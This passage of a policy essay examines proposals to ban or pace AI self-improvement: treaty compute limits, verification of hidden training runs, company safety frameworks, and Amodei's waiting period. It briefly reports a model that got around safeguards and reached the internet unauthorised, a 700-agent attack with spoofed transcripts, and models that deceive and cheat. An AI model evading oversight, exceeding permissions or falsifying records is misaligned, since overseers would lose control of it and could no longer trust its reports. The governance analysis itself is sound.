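| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

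The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train another like it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limited training operations instead. The technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

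To get approval for a run in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over all the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model started to show worrying abilities.

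The second part of the draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the work to check whether the operator had described it honestly. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training needs far more data to move between them than running a finished model does. This measure depends on the methods of 2025 and may work less well for reinforcement learning, where producing attempts takes up much of the time. The 16-chip limit fits the training limits fairly well, since a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

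The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, spreads training across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred of them are critical.

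The draft proposes a moratorium, with restrictions that would last until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. One possible condition for lifting them is years of demonstrated success in alignment research. As a last resort, countries could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop someone from building superintelligence.

The six activities are easier to judge under this draft because it matters much less whether an AI took part. The frontier run would be illegal no matter who designed it or signed off on it. Tuning a small model for 12 hours on 16 H100s would take about 7 × 10^20 operations, a fifteenth of the reporting threshold. It could still be illegal if the agent was looking for a more efficient way to train general-purpose models, as it could be if a human did the same work. The code suggestions would be legal whenever the researcher's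 project was legal.

### AI researchers under a research ban

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before anyone built an AI that could automate AI research. Their checks mostly show whether someone is training a new model. Showing that an existing model isn't doing forbidden research is much harder, because inspectors would need to know what it is working on. This didn't seem urgent in August 2025, since existing models were not clearly capable of advancing the field much. Scher and colleagues warned that the checks would become more expensive as models improved, and might become impossible.

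Their assumption is now out of date. According to Hobbhahn's figures, Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's internal AI research and development. Governments that signed the treaty today would have to monitor what models do as well as how companies train them, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive measures. Interviews and employment records would also be less useful. A secret project that once needed 200 researchers might need only 20 people and many agents, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers.

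Models that developers have already released are another problem. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them, so they would forbid only extensive further training. Many of these models can run on 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring, so someone could set agents to work on banned research without breaking the chip rules. The agents would still need computing power to test their ideas, and the cluster could perform only about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, even if it did nothing else. That is too few for frontier-scale experiments but enough for many small ones.

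### Why a chip limit isn't enough

Another commenter on ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* argued that the plan's main weakness is that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block better algorithms. Researchers can often develop a better training method on a modest number of chips.

Scher and colleagues agree, which is why they would restrict research. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the number needed today is N, then after t years it is

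N(t) = N / 3^t

At that rate, the computation needed to train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would drop below the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 15 months. After five and a half years, it would be only 10^22 operations, which 16 unmonitored H100s can perform in a week. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to shrink the 16-chip limit by a factor of three every year, and within about two and a half years a single H100 would exceed it. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

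The rate is uncertain. Patel and Han's experiments with small models imply a factor of about 1.9 a year, which would stretch the two and a half years to more than four. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The average rate could also rise if AI systems speed up the search for better methods.

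A limit on training therefore gains only a few years unless the research ban also works, and the research ban is harder to check. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips, but a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary hardware could escape notice. They still defend the ban because, without it, one of the two main sources of progress would continue. That is a good argument if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower would reasonably hesitate to make parts of computer science illegal, especially when the ban might not work.

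### Could a country hide a training run?

Anthropic argues that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The chips and electricity they need have many other uses, and whoever secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic still considers verification possible, and cites the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. But agreements like that took decades to build, and Anthropic doubts that the world has that long.

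How easily a country could hide a run depends on the size of the run. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues estimate each cluster would be to find, and how long the cluster would take to reach the prohibited level at the speed they assume.

| H100s in the cluster | Could authorities find it? | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Exempt from monitoring | 2 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months |
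| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Yes, it is hard to hide | 3 hours |

A country with 1,000 hidden chips could break the limit in under two weeks. But a training run a hundred times as large would take the same chips more than three years, so Anthropic's comparison applies better to a small violation than to a secret attempt to overtake the leading companies. Better algorithms would gradually make small violations more dangerous.

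Satellites can find large data centres, as they can missile silos. But while a silo is clearly part of a weapon, a satellite can't tell whether a data centre's chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Somebody has to go inside, or the chips have to report what they are doing. Chips that could do this reliably, even if a government tried to tamper with them, were probably two to five years away when Scher and colleagues wrote. Until then, checks would rely on people and cameras, as nuclear inspections do. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world.

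The inspection rules have a serious weakness, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own data centres. A country suspected of cheating would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only after the coalition's executive council had agreed to the inspection by consensus, and the council would start with just those two members. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and would have the technical body share everything it learns with them. That might be enough to warn of cheating, but it wouldn't get inspectors into the site.

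Even a perfect inspection of the chips would not be enough to enforce a rule against self-improvement, because it could show that a company had trained a model of a certain size but not whether an AI or engineers had designed the training run. Inspectors would need design documents, records of who approved what, and transcripts of the agents' work. The transcripts may be unreliable, since some from the Hugging Face attack were spoofed.

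### Nobody agrees on how to measure it

An inspector with all the records would still need a way to tell when AI assistance becomes self-improvement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that there is no agreed method for evaluating self-improvement. The commentary is about OpenAI's proposal for a federal law of the same name, which would make companies evaluate and report their progress towards self-improvement. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something experts can't yet define won't bind anyone until they can measure it.

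OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to develop the measurements with AI companies and others. Khan accepts that the centre needs the companies' expertise, but warns that "whoever defines the RSI [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". A company that helped write the test could steer the test away from the kind of automation it relies on most. To prevent this, Khan would have the centre publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say over the text.

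Agreeing on a definition could also take too long to keep up with the technology. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Four years later, Khan observes, the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled.

Khan was criticizing a system of controls, but the criticism applies equally to any ban that depends on the word "autonomously". ControlAI's broader wording rules out any AI contribution, so it needs no scale of autonomy, but inspectors would have to work out which contributions came from an AI. Anthropic has tried to do this for its own code, with full access to its systems, and admits that its method has gaps.

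## What do those who prefer controls propose?

People who prefer controls would let AI systems do AI research if developers meet conditions such as passing tests, letting in outside evaluators, or waiting before they use a new model to build the next one. The most detailed proposals come from the AI companies, which know the work best and have the most to lose from a ban.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

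Principle 22 (2017) does not define "strict safety and control measures." In September 2023, AI companies began to specify such measures in published safety frameworks, an idea METR had proposed that year. In most frameworks, the developer chooses capability thresholds, tests its models against them and adds safeguards when a model approaches one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, six of which (from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon) list AI research automation among the dangers.

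In 2025 the three leading developers had these thresholds for it:

| Framework | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | The model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | The model fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Lower: tighten security. Upper: halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
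| Anthropic, version 2.2 | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | The model speeds up progress so much that two average years fit into one | Lower: protect the weights and argue in writing that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned aims. Upper: also protect the weights from governments |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Protect the weights, more strictly at the upper level, and review a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

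These thresholds are far more specific than Principle 22, but a developer could still notice too late that it has crossed one. Suppose OpenAI produces new model generations five times as fast as in 2024, and "several months" means three. By the time it meets that part of the threshold, it will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers an agent that is better than human research scientists, which the company could notice sooner.

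The frameworks generally call for tests during training, before release and afterward, and for testers to draw out everything a model can do. But the tests measure performance on particular tasks, while the thresholds concern the pace of a whole company's progress or the replacement of its staff, so somebody has to judge whether the test results mean a threshold has been reached. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders makes the recommendation. Anthropic has relied partly on surveys of its researchers, which METR considered weak evidence.

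Even the pace of improvement can be disputed, because a company that doesn't want to have crossed a threshold can usually find a baseline under which it hasn't. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025. That sounds like Anthropic's upper threshold from 2025, but the threshold used the average pace from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline.

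Eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting development, and OpenAI's version 2 has the clearest. Its first real test came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two levels. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released the model. This was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards during development at the Critical level but not a permanent stop. If OpenAI treats self-improvement the same way, its upper threshold is a condition for continuing development rather than a red line.

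OpenAI has interrupted training in response to incidents, not because a model reached a self-improvement threshold. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

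Companies have both loosened and tightened these rules. Anthropic loosened its rules the most. Their third version, from February 2026, dropped the company's promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. It did promise to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

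Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, for reasons thezvi found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Autonomous replication isn't one of its three main categories either, although Principle 22 gave it the same weight as self-improvement. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimates that the new monitoring needs about 20% more computing. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage of a model's life, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring once the company's own staff use the model. DeepMind's version 3 had also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use. These changes matter because a model can speed up AI research without ever being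 released, and the main gap in the Venice statement was that it didn't cover this.

The frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But the law lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can still give itself more freedom by setting them higher.

### Anthropic's conditional pause

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others, which is hard because training runs are easy to hide. The checks would also have to prevent anyone from secretly using the pause to get ahead.

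The condition creates a coordination problem. If every company will pause only when the others do, then everyone pausing and everyone continuing are both stable outcomes, and at present everyone is continuing. A promise like Anthropic's can't change that by itself. It could matter a great deal once a government or a treaty gives the companies a way to stop at the same time, because a company that has publicly promised to pause if others do will find it embarrassing to refuse.

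Anthropic acknowledges that one company could pause immediately, but thinks this would mainly change who is in front. It says that a credible pause needs both a trigger and an end condition, but it has proposed neither. The Statement on Superintelligence does include an end condition.

### Pacing the Frontier

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to ..." automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later if necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasises that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause.

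thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures. An early tally suggested that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google DeepMind. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. No leading developer had agreed to the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. The 2026 letter got the support of two of them by asking for much less.

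The letter also brought together people who want quite different things. Dean Ball, who had criticised the Statement on Superintelligence for lacking detail, now works at OpenAI and signed because he thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wrote that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both can support the letter because a government needs much the same tools to enforce a slowdown as to enforce a ban. In either case, inspectors have to be able to find the chips and see what companies are doing with them.

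Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, thought the letter badly understated the danger. The letter begins by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares objected that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that engineers who disagreed that much about a bridge's safety would close it immediately. He also disliked the request for time to "develop security measures", because he thinks human security measures will be useless once recursive self-improvement is properly under way. He would have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control.

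Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, preferred Soares's wording but thought many signatories would not have signed a letter that said "stop". He is probably right, and Soares himself was glad the letter existed. Soares is right that "address emerging risks" could mean anything from today's misbehaving agents to human extinction. But he also praised the letter's plainest sentence, which warns of a real risk that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. That sentence makes it clear that the signatories were worried about more than chatbots.

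The careful wording may also reflect its intended audience. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic had just suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. The US government could therefore already delay a model's release, but it had no established way to slow the research that produces the next one.

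### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei has made the most specific proposal for slowing that research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he wants to slow down now but didn't in 2023. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had then. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those problems directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

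He still thinks that pausing or stopping AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", as Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not get powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that people can build it safely. In this essay, from November, he outlines a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that it would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

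- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors do.
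- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He calls this dangerous and doesn't think any company should do it. But he points out that AI companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on chips, so a law needs a principled line between such uses and full RSI. He proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

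The wait limits how fast the loop can run. If a company needs six months to produce a new model, a 60-day wait still leaves it four months in which the latest model can help. But if each model could build its successor in a week, the company would be limited to about five generations a year, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore has little effect at first and more as research speeds up, and nobody needs to measure how autonomous the research is.

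The waiting period would not forbid the weekend run, in which an agent builds and tests a successor without help. The company would only have to wait until day 61 to start the run. The government might stop it under one of the other four parts of the law, but the waiting period alone is a control. Much also depends on the phrase "significantly greater capabilities", because a company could divide one big improvement into ten small ones and argue that none is significant.

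Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, likes the idea but finds the wait of 60 to 90 days too short. In the AI Futures Project's model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed.

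Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the wait on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei says the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and started moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the pretraining delay would add only two or three days.

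Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about how little Anthropic would slow down. He had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After reading Amodei's new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumes that Claude needs six more generations once self-improvement takes off, so Anthropic's waits would add at most 84 days. Calling that inadequate is fair if the alternative is stopping. But in February Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally, and by November it was slowing down unilaterally, so its practice is now somewhat stricter than its policy.

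On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with companies proving that their safeguards work before they cross each new threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. OpenAI still intends to build an automated AI researcher. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, pairs that goal with finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". The Beijing clause similarly allows self-improvement with human approval and assistance, but it makes human involvement a requirement, whereas OpenAI presents it as a problem to solve.

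### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen report that he argued that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but that the rules don't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

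The second half of this objection fails because Amodei's law would apply only near the frontier. The first half is more serious. If the evaluators and audits cost $50 million a year, a company that spends $50 billion would hardly notice, but one that spends $500 million and hopes to reach the frontier would lose a tenth of its budget. The waiting period has the opposite effect. It applies to a model with much greater capabilities, so it mainly slows the leader, and a company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to suggest it.

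Sacks had made a different objection in September, when he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He also portrayed the alarm about AI as a political ploy, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Anthropic has since shown that a company can slow down alone without permission, but companies may need permission to slow down together, because competitors who agree to hold back a product could break antitrust law. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, though one morning's trading is only weak evidence that companies can afford some restraint.

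### Would a ban stop safety research?

The best argument against a flat ban is that it would stop AI systems from doing safety research. ControlAI's rule would forbid any AI from improving another AI, and that includes making it more honest. People would have to find and fix the faults in existing models by hand. If some country or company ignored the ban, safety researchers elsewhere would have to keep up with its AI-driven progress without using AI themselves.

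Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%, is good evidence that they would be giving up something valuable. The agents were working on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to do with AI. Anthropic measured success as

share of the gap closed = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

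The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which most need supervision.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported a broader result in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten faults in open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The models were again small, and people already knew how to measure the faults.

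Advocates of a ban can reply that the hardest part of safety research is telling which ideas are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this by having them choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

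With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points, so even the best model may have been only slightly better than a coin toss. The errors also add up over repeated judgements. In a three-round knockout contest between eight proposals, if each judgement is independent, the best proposal wins 46% of the time with a judge who is right 77% of the time, 22% with one who is right 60% of the time, and 12.5% by chance. An AI company that let its models choose the direction of safety research would often pursue the wrong idea, and might not find out until it relied on the result.

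These results support having people choose the safety research and AI systems carry it out. The Beijing clause would allow that, since people would approve the work and help with it. The argument about safety research is therefore strong against ControlAI's broad rule but fairly weak against a prohibition on the closed loop. ControlAI could reply that safety researchers can work slowly if nobody is building more capable AI, which is a good answer as long as the ban holds everywhere.

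An exemption for safety research would be the obvious compromise, and Anthropic's 14-day wait includes one, but it will be hard to police. The agents in the April experiment were looking for a way to use a weak supervisor to get better performance from a strong model. A company could accurately call that either safety research or a training method.

### Those who doubt the premise

Some critics think both camps are worried about the wrong thing. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, would open up self-improvement rather than restrict it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to have them, and that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. If self-improving AI is as powerful as its critics fear, anyone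 licensed to build it could dominate everyone else. Howard's concern therefore applies at least as strongly to Amodei's controls as to a ban, under which nobody would get a licence.

Openness also has a serious drawback, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A waiting period, an evaluator or an off switch works only on a model that somebody still controls. Howard's approach makes sense if many defenders with good AI can usually stop a few attackers, but it could go very badly if one attacker can do irreversible damage before the defenders stop them.

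Peter Salib, a law professor, doubts that AI systems would choose to improve themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI system able to build a more capable successor would face the same danger that people fear from more capable AI. The successor might have different aims, and the system might be unable to control it or keep it from pushing the system aside. Unless the system knew how to pass on its aims reliably, it would have good reason not to build the successor.

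Salib's argument is clever, and Anthropic similarly thinks future models might be wise enough to halt development if they can't make it safe. But the argument applies only to an AI that has lasting aims and decides for itself. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code because people ask it to. A reward-seeking model, which cares mainly about its score on the current task, might also build a successor without caring what happens afterwards. And an AI that had worked out how to pass on its aims would no longer have Salib's reason to wait, even if those aims were bad for people.

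Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence, partly because AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. They favour reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

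This fits Epoch AI's finding that models still do poorly at planning and judgement in ordinary work. Hospitals, courts and schools change slowly, and a much better model won't quickly alter that, but AI companies are institutions too, and they adopt their own models within weeks. The attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents also didn't depend on Hugging Face adopting anything.
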